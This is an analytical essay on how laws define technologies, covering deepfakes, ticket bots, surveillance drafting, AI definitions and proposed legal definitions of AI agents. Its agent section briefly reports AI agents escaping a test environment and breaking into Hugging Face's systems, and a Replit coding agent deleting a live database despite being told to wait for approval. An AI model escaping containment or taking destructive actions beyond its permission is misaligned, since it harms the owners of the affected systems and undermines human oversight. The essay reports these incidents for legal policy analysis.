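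The case that the word caused the gaps is strongest for some of the laws on "deepfakes". Early definitions in Texas and Delaware closely match the first deepfakes, since Texas covered only videos and Delaware named the original technique. A lobbyist, a court or a busy prosecutor would have had little apparent reason to want Texas to ban fake sexual videos but allow fake sexual photographs. The case is weaker for the realism test. The "fake" in "deepfake" may have encouraged it, but so did free-speech law and the habit of copying definitions from election laws, and Congress kept the test after replacing "deepfake" with "digital forgery".

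## Should a law name a technology at all?

A new word does not guarantee a better law, as "digital forgery" shows. Some legal scholars think legislators should stop looking for the right word and regulate what people do, whatever equipment they use. Others reply that such rules are too general for people to follow, and that a machine can make an old harm so easy to cause that it needs its own rule. The answer depends largely on whether a law forbids something or requires people to take steps in advance.

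### Verbs and nouns

Casey and Lemley argue in *You Might Be a Robot* (2020) that nobody has defined robots or AI well, and that a right definition may not exist. The machines are so varied and change so quickly that even a careful definition is likely to be too broad, too narrow or soon irrelevant.

Two recent bills in Congress show how a definition can be too narrow. The Humanoid ROBOT Act of 2025, which addresses the security risks of humanoid robots from certain countries, covers robots with a head, torso, arms and legs, or "any configuration that resembles a human silhouette". *Nobody Knows What a Robot Is* (2026), a commentary from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, points out that courts would have to decide whether this includes two-armed robots on wheels. The GUARD Act of 2026 would have intelligence agencies determine whether certain humanoid and four-legged robots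 belong on the list of equipment that the Federal Communications Commission may not approve. It defines these robots by whether they move on two or four limbs, which leaves out robots with wheels or six legs, though these can send video abroad just as easily.

The commission's category of "advanced robotic devices" avoids this problem because it does not depend on a robot's shape. The foundation also wants better definitions and has published a set for legislators to use in their bills.

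The examples of excessive breadth are less convincing. Insurance Journal's *How Laws Will Tell Humans From Robots Is No Joke* (2019), a commentary on Casey and Lemley's article, repeats their point that many refrigerators are technically "federal interest computers" under a 1980s cybersecurity statute. But that statute punishes people who break into computers, so it imposes no duties on refrigerator owners.

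Casey and Lemley also warn that California's 2018 law on online bots is so broad that carrying a smartphone might make someone a bot. The definition, which *I Smell a Bot* quotes, covers automated accounts where "all or substantially all" of the actions or posts are not the result of a person. That seems to exclude people who write their own posts. The law also applies only to someone who uses a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity to sell something or influence a vote, so even a broad definition of "bot" would do little harm.

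Casey and Lemley mainly propose regulating "verbs, not nouns" wherever possible. When a law has to distinguish robots from other things, they want courts to decide case by case, using six functional criteria. They call this Turing's Razor, after the computer scientist Alan Turing, who avoided defining intelligence and asked whether anyone could tell a machine's behaviour from a person's. If a law must contain a definition, they want regulators to write it and treat it as temporary.

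Case-by-case judgment works better for settling lawsuits than for planning products, because a company deciding whether to apply for a permit can't wait for a lawsuit to find out if it needs one.

### The ticket law that never mentions bots

The Better Online Ticket Sales Act of 2016, or BOTS Act, is a good test of the verb approach. Legislators worried about software that bought up concert tickets for resale, but the Act's text never uses the word "bot". It forbids "any person" to circumvent a security measure or other technological control that a ticket seller uses online to enforce purchasing limits or the order of purchases.

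In 2025 the Federal Trade Commission sued Key Investment Group, a ticket reseller, and several associates. The commission alleges that they obtained more than 13,000 Ticketmaster accounts and used false names, hundreds of SIM cards and services that disguised their internet addresses. They allegedly bought 273 tickets to one Taylor Swift concert through 49 accounts. The resellers replied that the BOTS Act did not apply to them because they did not use bots.

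Judge George Levi Russell III rejected this argument in *Federal Trade Commission v. Key Investment Group LLC* (US District Court for the District of Maryland, 2026). He held that "any person" includes people who don't use bots and that a law's title cannot limit its plain text. He added that people working together could cause the same harm as software. Senator Marsha Blackburn, one of the Act's drafters, told the court that she had never meant it to cover only bots. The judge didn't need her statement to reach his ruling, and a recollection ten years later is weak evidence of what Congress intended.

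The resellers also argued that the law was too vague when applied to people who do not use bots. A law is too vague if it gives ordinary people no reasonable opportunity to understand what it prohibits, or if it encourages arbitrary enforcement. Russell found that the BOTS Act did neither, so a rule can give fair warning without naming a technology.

The ruling only allows the case to go ahead, and the resellers can still argue that Ticketmaster understood or encouraged their methods (The Daily Record, *Taylor Swift Eras ticket markup case*, 2026). The verb "circumvent" can also be hard to apply. The Swift concert had a limit of six tickets, and the 49 accounts bought fewer than six each on average, so the commission has to show that one buyer behind many accounts "circumvents" a limit that each account may have obeyed.

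The Act's scope still depends on a named technology, but Congress named the seller's instead of defining the attacker's. The Act protects controls on websites and online services, so it would not cover a reseller who paid 50 students to queue at a box office.

### How general can a rule be?

Bennett Moses (2007), in *Recurring Dilemmas*, uses a hypothetical law on car brakes to show the limits of general rules. A law requiring anti-lock brakes in every new car would be unfair to a company with a different system that works as well. Legislators could instead require cars to stop within a certain distance on a wet road. That would treat all brakes alike, but it would exclude a future car that stops slowly and bounces harmlessly off whatever it hits. A rule against harmful collisions would allow that car but might not cover a vehicle that flies. The only rule certain to treat every future invention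 fairly is something like "All must act so as to preserve human life", which is too vague to guide a carmaker.

She recommends writing a law around the most general goal that still works in practice. In a 2013 article she argued that "technology" is a poor target for regulation, because the reasons to regulate, such as safety or privacy, are rarely specific to it. In her view, legislators should ask how the law needs to change when people can do new things.

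Bennett Moses explains that some advocates of "technology-neutral" laws want the law to treat existing competitors alike, as the stopping-distance rule does, while others want it to keep working as technology changes, which is much harder. Reed (2007), in *Taking Sides on Technology Neutrality*, also found that people use the term in different senses, and questioned whether neutrality achieves what legislators want. In 2006, Bert-Jaap Koops, a Dutch scholar of law and technology, described the underlying conflict between making a law abstract enough to last and making it specific enough for people to know how it applies to them.

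General rules can also become outdated when prices change. Some American states once let landowners claim for damage by wandering cattle only if they had built a proper fence. This protected the open range as long as fencing a large area was expensive. Then barbed wire made fencing cheap, Bennett Moses writes, and statutes meant to let animals roam no longer had that effect, even though their wording was as clear as before.

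Kaminski (2023), in *Technological “Disruption” of the Law’s Imagined Scene*, attributes failures like this to the setting policymakers had in mind. They struck a balance for that setting, and a new use of technology can upset the balance even if everyone obeys the law.

### Reasons to name the technology

The best argument for technology-specific laws is that a large enough change in cost or scale can turn a tolerable act into a harmful one, as the barbed wire example illustrates. Bennett Moses gives the modern example of junk faxes, which it may be reasonable to restrict more than junk email because the costs differ. A rule on "unsolicited messages" would treat them alike. The same reasoning supports separate rules for police drones, which are much cheaper than helicopters.

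The argument about fair warning has two weaknesses. A technical term helps people only if they know what it covers, and New York City's task force could not agree whether "automated decision system" covered a spreadsheet. Describing the technology also doesn't make the rest of a law clear. The judge who found California's election deepfake law too vague objected partly to its standard for harm to a candidate's prospects, which would be just as unclear in a law about leaflets.

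Fair warning matters more when a law imposes duties on people who have done nothing wrong. A ban on discrimination need not mention the employer's software, but a law that requires a yearly audit must specify what the auditor should examine. Registration, labelling and licensing rules must also name what they cover.

In 2010 the law professor Paul Ohm argued that surveillance laws have an advantage when they cover only one technology. Such a law stops fitting when people move to another technology, so legislators have to reconsider how much power the police should have, and the public gets another chance to object.

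A rule written for one technology may not suit others. Congress wrote the pen register rules for devices that recorded the numbers someone dialled, then in 2001 extended them to "dialing, routing, addressing, or signaling information" in electronic communications generally. Police could then collect data about people's emails under the same lenient standard, although a record of someone's internet use can reveal much more than a list of phone numbers. By contrast, Cooper (2026) argues in *Harmonizing ECPA to Close Gaps and Increase Statutory Coherence* that communications privacy law needs technology-neutral rules, because forty years of technological change have exposed gaps and inconsistencies in the 1986 act that contains the pen register rules.

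Which of them is right depends partly on what happens when a law does not mention a technology. If police need legal authority to use a device, Ohm's approach protects the public, because police have no authority to use a device the law omits. But if police may do anything the law does not forbid, they are free to use a device it omits, as in Florida, where officers can avoid the drone law by using a crewed plane.

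Specific bills may also be easier to pass, because voters understand "ticket bots" more readily than "circumventing access controls". There is little direct evidence for this. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) reports hundreds of new proposals a year aimed at particular technological threats in Congress alone, but that figure doesn't show whether such bills pass more easily. The article argues for restraint, because forecasts about technology are unreliable and early laws can lead to biased enforcement or let an industry capture its regulator.

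Even if a popular word wins votes, it need not appear in the operative text. The BOTS Act uses "bots" only in its title, and the Maryland court gave the word no effect there. In *Bond*, by contrast, "chemical weapon" was the defined term, so its ordinary meaning mattered. Houston's council also avoided a popular word in 2018, when a company planned to open what the press called a robot brothel, so officials did not have to decide whether a doll was a robot. The city instead banned sex with an "anthropomorphic device" at sexually oriented businesses, according to Insurance Journal's *Houston City Council Pulls Plug on Proposed Robot Brothel* (2018).

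### Five drafts of one law

Suppose a legislature wants to stop people from secretly filming others in their homes. It could write the law in at least five ways:

- **Technical definition:** Nobody may film the inside of a home with an unmanned aircraft that carries a camera.
- **Functional definition:** Nobody may, without consent, aim at a home any device that can show what people inside are doing without their noticing.
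- **Harm-based rule:** Nobody may seriously invade the privacy of people in their home by secretly watching or recording them.
- **Broad word with exclusions:** Nobody may film the inside of a home with a camera without consent. "Camera" does not include doorbell cameras, baby monitors or dashboard cameras.
- **Short definition that an agency updates:** Nobody may secretly record people in their home with a surveillance device, which means any device that can watch a home unnoticed and is on the privacy agency's list.

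The table applies the drafts to four cases. The last is already technically possible, since researchers have worked out people's positions from how Wi-Fi signals bounce off their bodies.

| Draft | A drone with a long lens films a bedroom | A landlord hides a camera in a smoke alarm | A neighbour's doorbell camera catches part of a front room | A stranger tracks people through a wall with Wi-Fi |
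|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | Covered | Gap | Outside | Gap |
| Functional | Covered | Covered | Covered, which is probably overreach | Covered |
| Harm-based | Covered | Covered | Probably outside, because the invasion is minor | Probably covered |
| Exclusions | Covered | Covered | Outside | Gap, because there is no camera |
| Agency list | Covered once drones are on the list | Covered once hidden cameras are on the list | Outside unless the agency adds doorbells | Gap until the agency acts |

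The harm-based rule does best here, but two of its answers are only probable. A court has to decide whether an invasion is serious, usually after it has happened. The other drafts have different weaknesses:

| Draft | Who decides doubtful cases | How somebody could evade it | How it ages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | Courts, often with engineers as witnesses | Hang the camera from a balloon | Badly, because new devices fall outside |
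| Functional | Courts, by asking what the device can do | Split the function between two products | Wording lasts, but overreach grows as ordinary products gain the function |
| Harm-based | Courts, one dispute at a time | Keep each intrusion too small to seem serious | Wording lasts, but its meaning changes with people's expectations |
| Exclusions | The legislature for products on the list, and courts for the rest | Build a spy camera into a working doorbell | Harmless new products stay covered until somebody amends the list |
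| Agency list | The agency, then courts if somebody challenges it | Use a new device before the agency lists it, or lobby the agency | Well if the agency has staff and political support, otherwise badly |

Expectations can change the meaning of a general rule. In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), for example, the Supreme Court held that federal agents needed a warrant to aim a thermal camera at a house, partly because the device was "not in general public use". Anyone can now buy a thermal camera that plugs into a phone. If courts apply that phrase strictly, the protection will shrink as more people buy these cameras, even if nobody amends the rule.

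Agencies vary in how quickly they update their definitions. The Federal Communications Commission adjusted the scope of its import ban within seven months, while California's Department of Motor Vehicles took more than nine years after the dispute with Uber to add a vehicle's design goal to its definition.

The best draft of this law would probably combine the harm-based rule with a list of examples, such as drones, hidden cameras and devices that detect people through walls. Bennett Moses recommends general terms with a non-exclusive list, which shows people what the legislature has in mind without excluding everything else. The examples need to differ as much as possible, as a drone and a smoke alarm with a hidden camera do, or a court may read the general words as narrowly as Holmes read "vehicle" in *McBoyle*.

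If the legislature also wanted every camera to signal that it was recording, a rule about harm would not be enough, because manufacturers would need to know before they built a product whether it counted as a camera. The law could still leave the method open, as the stopping-distance rule does for brakes, by requiring any signal that people can notice from ten metres, rather than specifically a red light.

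### Advice from a handbook on defining AI

Cavello, Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Technologies of our Time*, a handbook from the policy organisation Aspen Digital, help legislators choose a definition of AI. They maintain that no single definition is correct, and trace almost every one in existing or proposed law to four families:

| Family | Original source | What it emphasises |
|---|---|---|
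| Artificial intelligence | A US defence act of 2018 | Techniques, and tasks that seem to need human abilities |
| AI system | The OECD's 2019 recommendation | Capability and autonomy |
| Automated decision system | The Algorithmic Accountability Act, introduced in 2019 | Effects on decisions |
| General-purpose AI | The EU's AI Act | Models with many possible uses |

The handbook's interviews with legislative staff found that drafters often copy a definition whole, even for a law with a very different goal. They copy the defence act's definition most often. One of its five alternative parts covers any artificial system that solves tasks requiring "human-like perception, cognition, planning, learning, communication, or physical action", which could include a washing machine if read literally.

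This breadth was useful to the Department of Defense, which wanted a common vocabulary for planning and budgets. Including a washing machine in a budget category does little harm, but legally requiring its manufacturer to assess it would waste the manufacturer's time. The handbook shows where each definition came from, which would help a drafter notice when one was written for a purpose other than regulation.

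In a closing chapter, Garcia advises legislators to ask first whether their law must target AI specifically to meet its objectives. If not, a law about conduct, responsibility or harm may last longer. This test works for covert filming, since a person filmed in a bedroom is equally exposed whether or not the camera uses AI. It is less useful for choosing among the other four drafts once a legislature has decided that it needs a definition.

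Garcia also observes that companion terms, such as "high-risk system" or "consequential decision", often do most to set a law's scope, and may sometimes be enough without a definition of AI. Robodebt supports this suggestion, because without the AI Act's definition of AI, the EU's high-risk rules on benefits could cover a similar scheme, though they would also cover an ordinary spreadsheet in a benefits office.

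The handbook's history offers some evidence that functional definitions last. After ChatGPT appeared in 2022, the OECD revised its definition to cover systems that generate text and images, while the Algorithmic Accountability Act's definition needed no update. However, Congress never passed that act, so no company had a reason to try to evade it.

The draft that relies on an agency to list spy cameras could still work, as long as Congress clearly grants the agency that power and sets limits on it. For forty years, American courts generally accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, and Bennett Moses counted on this doctrine to settle doubts about new technology. The Supreme Court ended the doctrine in 2024, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. The handbook concludes that legislators can no longer leave definitions to agencies, which is too pessimistic, because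 the Court recognised in the same ruling that Congress may expressly authorise an agency to define a term.

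## "Agent": three meanings and the first attempts at a legal definition

Some legislators are now trying to define "agent", a popular name for software that carries out tasks with little supervision. Lawyers used the word for centuries before computer scientists adopted it, and companies now use it to sell products that may fit neither profession's meaning. A California bill defined agents by what they can do, a bill in Congress defines them by whose permission they have, and the EU left the word out of its AI Act.

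### A representative, a program and a product

In agency law, an agent is a person who agrees to act for another person, the principal, and under the principal's control. An auctioneer selling a painting for its owner, for example, can commit the owner to a sale and owes the owner a duty of loyalty, which rules out secretly buying the painting through a friend. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American case law, says that a computer program cannot be an agent in this sense. It treats a program as an instrument of its user, who bears the consequences if the program malfunctions.

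Computer scientists use the word much more broadly. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) cites the standard textbook definition, which covers anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it. Such an agent needs neither a principal nor a language model. *Agentic AI* (Darous, 2026), an article for the French data protection authority, gives robot vacuum cleaners and computer-controlled video game characters as older examples.

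In marketing, an agent is usually a language model that can use tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs code. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, found that researchers have no accepted definition and that leading companies emphasise different features. OpenAI describes agents as systems that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", wording that resembles the language of agency law. Anthropic's definition concerns a model's control over its own process and tools, and does not mention a user. Darous points out that companies and the public also call simple chatbots "conversational agents", even when the chatbots can only answer questions.

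The confusion affects how people use these products. Lassiter and Bent cite a 2026 study by Shome and colleagues in which some users were wrong about when they had to take over from an agent. Others hesitated to give it instructions because they did not know how much it would do.

### The electronic agent of 1999

American contract law has defined one kind of software agent since the 1990s, when businesses were starting to order goods from each other by computer. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, a model law that every state except New York has adopted, defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means used to start an action or respond to electronic records "without review or action by an individual". Under the act, two such programs can form a contract even if nobody knew about it at the time.

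This definition does not require an agent to be intelligent, so it covers a website's checkout page or a program that reorders printer paper. The breadth causes little trouble because the act does not require anyone to register or audit these programs. The act mainly establishes that an order can be binding even if no person looked at it.

The drafters' official comments describe an electronic agent as a tool of the person who uses it, so it owes nobody the loyalty that the word "agent" implies. The drafters also foresaw that programs might one day learn from experience and act autonomously, and they left it to courts to adapt the definition.

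### "AI agent" and "agentic AI"

The OECD, whose definition of AI many laws have copied, tried to clarify the newer terms in February 2026 with *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations*. The paper compared existing definitions and found a difference between "AI agent" and "agentic AI", summarised in an article on the OECD's website, *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*. An AI agent perceives and acts with some autonomy, using tools to achieve specific goals. "Agentic AI" generally refers to several coordinated agents that divide up a complex objective and pursue it over a long period with minimal supervision.

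The OECD's distinction describes how people use the terms, but it would work badly as a legal boundary. "Agentic" looks like the adjective for "agent", and few readers would guess that it requires more than one agent. The number of agents is also a poor measure of danger. Osmond and Jego (2026) note in *Mind the Gap* that a single model with permission to change a live database is highly agentic, while a group of models that only exchange messages may have little effect outside the group. A law on "agentic AI" in the OECD's sense could fail to cover the single model.

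### California's SB 1106, version by version

Senator Christopher Cabaldon's SB 1106 would have defined "agentic artificial intelligence" in California law. The bill would have required the state's emergency office to consider agentic AI when analysing threats to infrastructure, and a later amendment would have added the state's own AI agents to its yearly inventory of high-risk decision systems. The bill imposed no duties on companies, and its definition mattered mainly because later laws could reuse it.

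The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1106* (2026), an analysis for a hearing on 1 July, sets out the June version. It covered only "stochastic" AI that was capable of all of the following:

- pursuing multistep or abstract objectives by dividing them into tasks or delegating them
- carrying out actions, such as running code, making purchases or logging into accounts
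- "egressing the network or shell", which roughly means reaching beyond its own computer network or the program that accepts its commands

"Stochastic" means involving chance. A language model calculates the probability of each possible next piece of text and normally picks at random from the more likely ones. A developer can remove most of the randomness by making the model always pick the most likely piece. This would not make an agent safer, but the developer could then argue that the law no longer applied.

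The Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, supported the bill on condition that the definition changed. It objected that "stochastic" describes today's language models but not every agent, and that enforcers would have to establish how stochastic a system was. It also objected to requiring all three capabilities, because an agent confined to a company's network could then delete all the customer records without being covered by the bill. It expected details such as network access to become outdated.

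The group's own draft required only one of the capabilities, but it covered only AI "with multiple coordinated AI agents", which would have excluded every agent that works alone. The draft also left "AI agents" undefined, much as the theft law in *McBoyle* used "vehicle" to define "motor vehicle".

The committee's analysis called the June definition "neither simple nor broad", and argued that an umbrella definition should be both. Businesses and courts need to know what a law covers without studying how a product works, and a definition tied to current techniques will not cover later ones. Legislators can also narrow a broad term for a particular law more easily than they can widen a narrow one. To show how fast such terms spread, the analysis noted that California's definition of AI appeared in 13 sections of the state's codes 18 months after it took effect.

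That count is a good reason to write the definition carefully, but it does not show that a broader definition is better. A mistake in the definition would affect all 13 sections. A broad definition may do little harm in an inventory, but if a licensing law borrowed it unchanged, harmless products could require permits.

The committee replaced the definition with plainer text from Cabaldon. Agentic AI now meant a system that can work towards a complex or abstract goal by dividing up the work, or handing it on, without help. The system also had to adjust its behaviour based on results "rather than waiting for user instruction or consent", and be able to act in the world. The new text dropped "stochastic" and made purchases and network access examples instead of conditions. In the amended bill, which GovBuddy's *SB 1106* (2026) reproduces, the list of examples breaks off at "operating outside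 its own", where the missing word is probably "network" or "environment".

The new text also made it unclear whether the definition covers agents that ask for consent. In June, an agent's methods "may include" acting without consent. In July, acting without consent became part of the test, so a coding agent that stops for approval at every step could have met the June definition but not the July one. Supporters could answer that the test is what a system "can" do, and that a user can often switch the approvals off. The committee's analysis had outlined another definition that would have avoided this problem by covering systems that act "autonomously or semi-autonomously".

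The bill had passed the Senate by 39 votes to 0, and nobody had registered opposition. On 5 August the Assembly Appropriations Committee moved it to the suspense file, where it puts bills that would cost the state money. On 13 August it held the bill in committee, which usually ends a bill's chances for the session. The committee rarely gives reasons, so there is no sign that the definition was the reason.

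### Permission as the test

The June 2026 draft of the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026) defines a "custodial user agent" as a software-based agent that a user has "expressly authorized" to deal with a large online platform on the user's behalf. The agent must do so in a "transparent, documented, scope-limited, and revocable manner". A platform is large if it had more than 50 million American customers or subscribers in any month of the past year.

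These platforms would have to admit custodial user agents on the same terms as the users themselves. Providers of these agents would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission. An agent could not benefit at the user's expense, would have to keep records of its actions, and could pass its authority to another company's agent only with the user's specific permission. Goodman (2026), in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, gives the example of an Amazon customer, who could shop through an independent agent. If she used Alexa instead, Amazon would have to make sure that Alexa served her interests and not Amazon's. Warner introduced the bill on 21 July, and it went to the Commerce Committee, according to the official record, the U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026).

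The definition does not test for autonomy, which is difficult for regulators to measure, and permission can leave a record that they can check. *A Framework for America's AI Future* (2026), a booklet from Senator Mark Warner's office that explains his AI bills to the public, instead describes an agent as a system that perceives its surroundings and makes decisions "with minimal human oversight".

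Basing the test on permission weakens the draft because it makes good behaviour part of the definition. Software that acts secretly, or that a user cannot stop, arguably falls outside the definition of a custodial user agent and so escapes the duties that would matter most. Platforms could refuse to admit unregistered agents, but the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the bill does not address an agent that controls the user's own browser and appears to the platform to be the user.

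The definition also excludes agents that do not work for a consumer. On the day Warner introduced the bill, OpenAI reported that its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, a research group that evaluates AI, investigated and found that about 700 agents carried out the attack. Warner cited the incident when presenting the bill, but no platform user had authorised those agents, so the definition would not cover them. A companion bill that would require security tests before companies release advanced models is more relevant to the incident.

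The draft also overreaches by counting people as providers even if they run an agent only for themselves. Someone who writes a short script to check their own orders might have to register with the federal government before connecting it to a shop's official interface.

### The EU's law without the word

In *AI Agents Under EU Law*, Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) argue that the EU deliberately left "agent" out of its AI Act so that it would not have to update the definition for each new design. The Act covers AI systems with "varying levels of autonomy", including agents that need confirmation for every action. Separate rules for general-purpose models usually apply to the model inside the agent. One product can therefore create duties for both the company that supplies the model and the one that builds the agent.

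The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* also says the existing definitions are enough. It says a model's autonomy and use of tools can help determine whether the model counts as a systemic risk, which brings stricter duties, but it calls the Commission's views on agents "only preliminary". Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI agents covered by EU rules ‘mainly’ as general-purpose AI systems*, reports similar comments by Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, who said in April that the AI Office was still assessing the new risks.

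The other duties that apply to an agent depend on its use. Nannini and colleagues classify a recruitment agent that screens CVs as high-risk, while a similarly built customer-service agent normally has to meet only transparency rules. Classifying by use works well for an agent with one job but less well for a general office assistant, because the Act relies heavily on the provider's stated purpose.

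Osmond and Jego go further and argue that "intended purpose" cannot suit software that chooses its own steps. This seems too strong, since a company can declare that its agent is not intended for use in recruitment without predicting every step it will take. Nannini and colleagues conclude, however, that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if its behaviour changes in ways that nobody can trace.

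### Eleven documents and four mistakes

Osmond and Jego surveyed eleven "instruments" that define agentic AI or deal with it under another name. They use "instruments" broadly, to include an academic working paper and a press release from the Bank of Singapore as well as the AI Act and guidance from several governments. They found no widely adopted, binding legal definition of agentic AI, though American law has the older term "electronic agent".

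They identify four recurring mistakes:

- describing software as if it reasoned and made judgments like a person
- counting only groups of agents as agentic
- treating autonomy as a matter of degree
- claiming that agents learn from experience, when the underlying model usually stays fixed and the program merely adds notes on earlier work to the model's input

In their view, a loop makes software agentic. A program runs the model, carries out the action specified in the model's text, adds the result to the model's input and runs the model again. They want regulators to examine the permissions and barriers around this loop instead of the model's supposed judgment.

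This is useful advice, because an inspector can check whether an agent has a company's bank password. Their argument against degrees of autonomy is less convincing. Two agents can run the same loop while only one pauses before each payment, and a law may reasonably treat them differently. Their proposed definition also repeats much of the vocabulary they criticise, describing an "autonomous" system that perceives and plans "with minimal human intervention". It requires the system to operate within "prescribed instructions and guardrails", so read literally, it no longer covered OpenAI's agents once they escaped.

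### Six cases

The table applies five definitions to six kinds of software. The results are based only on the wording of each definition, and a law's other provisions may narrow its scope.

| | "Electronic agent" (1999) | SB 1106, June text | SB 1106, July text | "Custodial user agent" (June draft) | "AI system" (EU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot that searches the web | Fits | Probably fits, if it plans several searches | Probably fits, for the same reason | Outside, unless it uses someone's account on a large platform | Fits |
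| A script that pays a bill every month | Fits | Outside | Outside | May fit, if the user authorised it on a large platform | Outside, because people wrote all its rules |
| A trading program that learns from past prices | Fits | Doubtful: it may involve no chance and no division into tasks | Doubtful: it may not divide its goal into tasks | Outside, unless a customer authorised it on a large platform | Fits |
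| A coding agent that asks for approval at each step | Doubtful, because a person reviews each action | Fits, if it can reach beyond its network or shell | Doubtful, because it waits for consent | Usually outside | Fits |
| A shopping agent for consumers | Fits | Fits | Fits | Fits, if properly authorised | Fits |
| A team of agents that tests a company's software | Fits | Fits, if it can reach beyond its network or shell | Fits | Outside | Fits |

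The shopping agent is the only one that clearly fits every definition. It also resembles the holiday-booking software that the California committee's analysis uses to introduce agentic AI. Both versions of SB 1106 handle less typical cases badly. They probably cover a chatbot that only reads web pages, because a search engine is an external tool, but they may miss a trading program that could lose large sums in minutes.

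### Levels of autonomy for agents

Legislators could avoid a single boundary by grading agents. Feng and colleagues propose five levels, named after the user's role:

| Level | User's role | What the user does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Directs the work, with help from the agent on request |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work, and can take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | Gives advice and preferences while the agent leads |
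| 4 | Approver | Steps in only to remove an obstacle or sign off on an important action |
| 5 | Observer | Watches, and can switch the agent off |

They treat autonomy as a design decision separate from the agent's capabilities, so a developer could build the same model into an agent at any level. This makes the scale useful to designers, but like SAE's driving levels, it reflects what the designer intends. If legal duties began at level 4, a developer could call its product level 3 and point to a screen where users leave comments. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a method for companies that build their own agents, already uses these levels to help decide how strictly to control each agent. It cites the SAE scale as an example of how levels can "anchor regulation", although California ran into trouble when it used that scale this way.

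Feng and colleagues partly answer this by proposing that outsiders certify the level. A developer would give a government agency or another independent body a working agent and evidence of how it behaves. The body would test the agent on tasks without human help, then add help in stages until it succeeded often enough, and assign the level based on how much help it needed.

The test would be better than a declaration on a form, but it mixes autonomy with competence. An agent that never asks permission and often fails would need more help to pass, so it could receive a lower autonomy level than a reliable agent, even though it may be more dangerous. The developer would also need a new certificate whenever the agent gained a new tool.

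Autonomy is also a poor measure of power. Feng and colleagues compare two agents: one can use only a calculator but runs all day without supervision, and the other has many tools but often asks for feedback. The calculator agent is more autonomous, but the other could do far more damage.

### Clicking "approve"

If a law exempted any agent that asks a person before it acts, a programmer might receive hundreds of requests a day, nearly all harmless, and start approving them without reading them. Feng and colleagues worry about such "rubber stamping" at level 4. They also point out that an agent that needs only a simple approval to do something risky carries risks similar to those of an agent that needs no approval. The approval would become the kind of nominal human review that already weakens laws on automated decisions.

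An instruction to wait for approval can also fail. The California committee's analysis quotes a report that in July 2025 a coding agent from Replit deleted a live database with data on more than 1,200 executives. The user, entrepreneur Jason Lemkin, had told it not to proceed without human approval.

A technical barrier, such as a password the agent cannot obtain until somebody approves, is more reliable than an instruction. A law could require barriers for particular actions, such as deleting records or paying more than a set amount, whatever the agent's level. Choosing those actions is difficult because an agent can also do serious damage through many small steps that each look harmless.

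### Loyalty and blame

People may expect software called an "agent" to be loyal, as a human agent must be. Senator Mark Warner's bill would make this expectation law by imposing what his office's *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section* calls "fiduciary-like legal obligations". The June draft places most of these duties on the agent itself, which must act with the care of "an ordinarily prudent person". Because software cannot pay a fine, the draft also requires providers to take reasonable measures to ensure compliance, and holds them responsible for a "pattern or practice" of violations by their agents. Read literally, the draft might not hold a provider that had taken those measures responsible for a single disastrous purchase.

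Goodman traces these duties to an earlier proposal to make online platforms "information fiduciaries", with obligations like those of doctors and lawyers. That proposal did not depend on calling anyone an agent, so the word "agent" may not be the reason for the duties. Goodman also doubts that providers could prove an agent's loyalty with current technology. If a customer cares about both price and ethics, an agent may have to guess which matters more, and a wrong guess could look like favouritism towards a seller.

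The word can also suggest that the software is to blame. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), an airline's chatbot had wrongly told a customer that a bereavement discount could be claimed after the trip. A tribunal in British Columbia understood the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected that argument and awarded about C$650 in damages, without needing to define "agent".

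California has since ruled out a similar defence through AB 316, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in October 2025. In *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), from the Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, the bill's author welcomed it as a guardrail that would hold up as technology changes. Under the text in Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, a defendant who developed, modified or used AI may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". Because the rule covers AI in general, a victim does not have to prove that a product was an agent.

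The prohibition took effect in January 2026, and the law firm Baker Botts calls it "narrow but targeted". Defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability, and according to AGORA, a database of AI laws, they can present evidence that others were at fault. A developer could therefore argue that nobody could have foreseen what its agent would do, which is close to the argument that the statute forbids. The statute also has no rule for dividing the loss among the user, the company that built the agent and the supplier of the model.

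Existing agency law has rules for dividing losses. Davis Wright Tremaine imagines a user who asks for "a good hotel in New York" and gets a much more expensive booking than expected. If a human assistant had made the booking, a court would ask whether the user had given the hotel reason to believe the assistant had authority. If so, the user would have to pay the hotel, but could recover the money from an assistant who had ignored instructions. Warner's bill does not settle who bears such a loss, although it would have a group of federal agencies develop proposals on mistakes and fraud.

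The comparison fails at the last step because software has no money, and the law would have to make its provider pay instead. Noam Kolt, a legal scholar whose work Goodman discusses, finds that the duty of loyalty is also hard to transfer and would need new mechanisms in both the design and regulation of agents. Under the *Restatement*'s simpler rule, the user of an instrument is bound as if they had clicked the button themselves, which is hard on consumers who cannot inspect the software. The 1999 act lets people undo some mistakes they make when dealing with another person's electronic agent, but not mistakes made by their own agent.

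Courts can sometimes apply ordinary contract law to automated transactions. In *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), Singapore's highest court considered automated cryptocurrency trades made at about 250 times the market price, which the exchange had cancelled as an obvious mistake. The court ruled that the trades were binding, after asking what the programmer had known and believed when writing the trading software. It could do this because the software did only what its programmer had specified. The programmer's knowledge would explain much less about why an agent that makes its own plans agreed to a price.

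## "Frontier model": a relative word turned into fixed numbers

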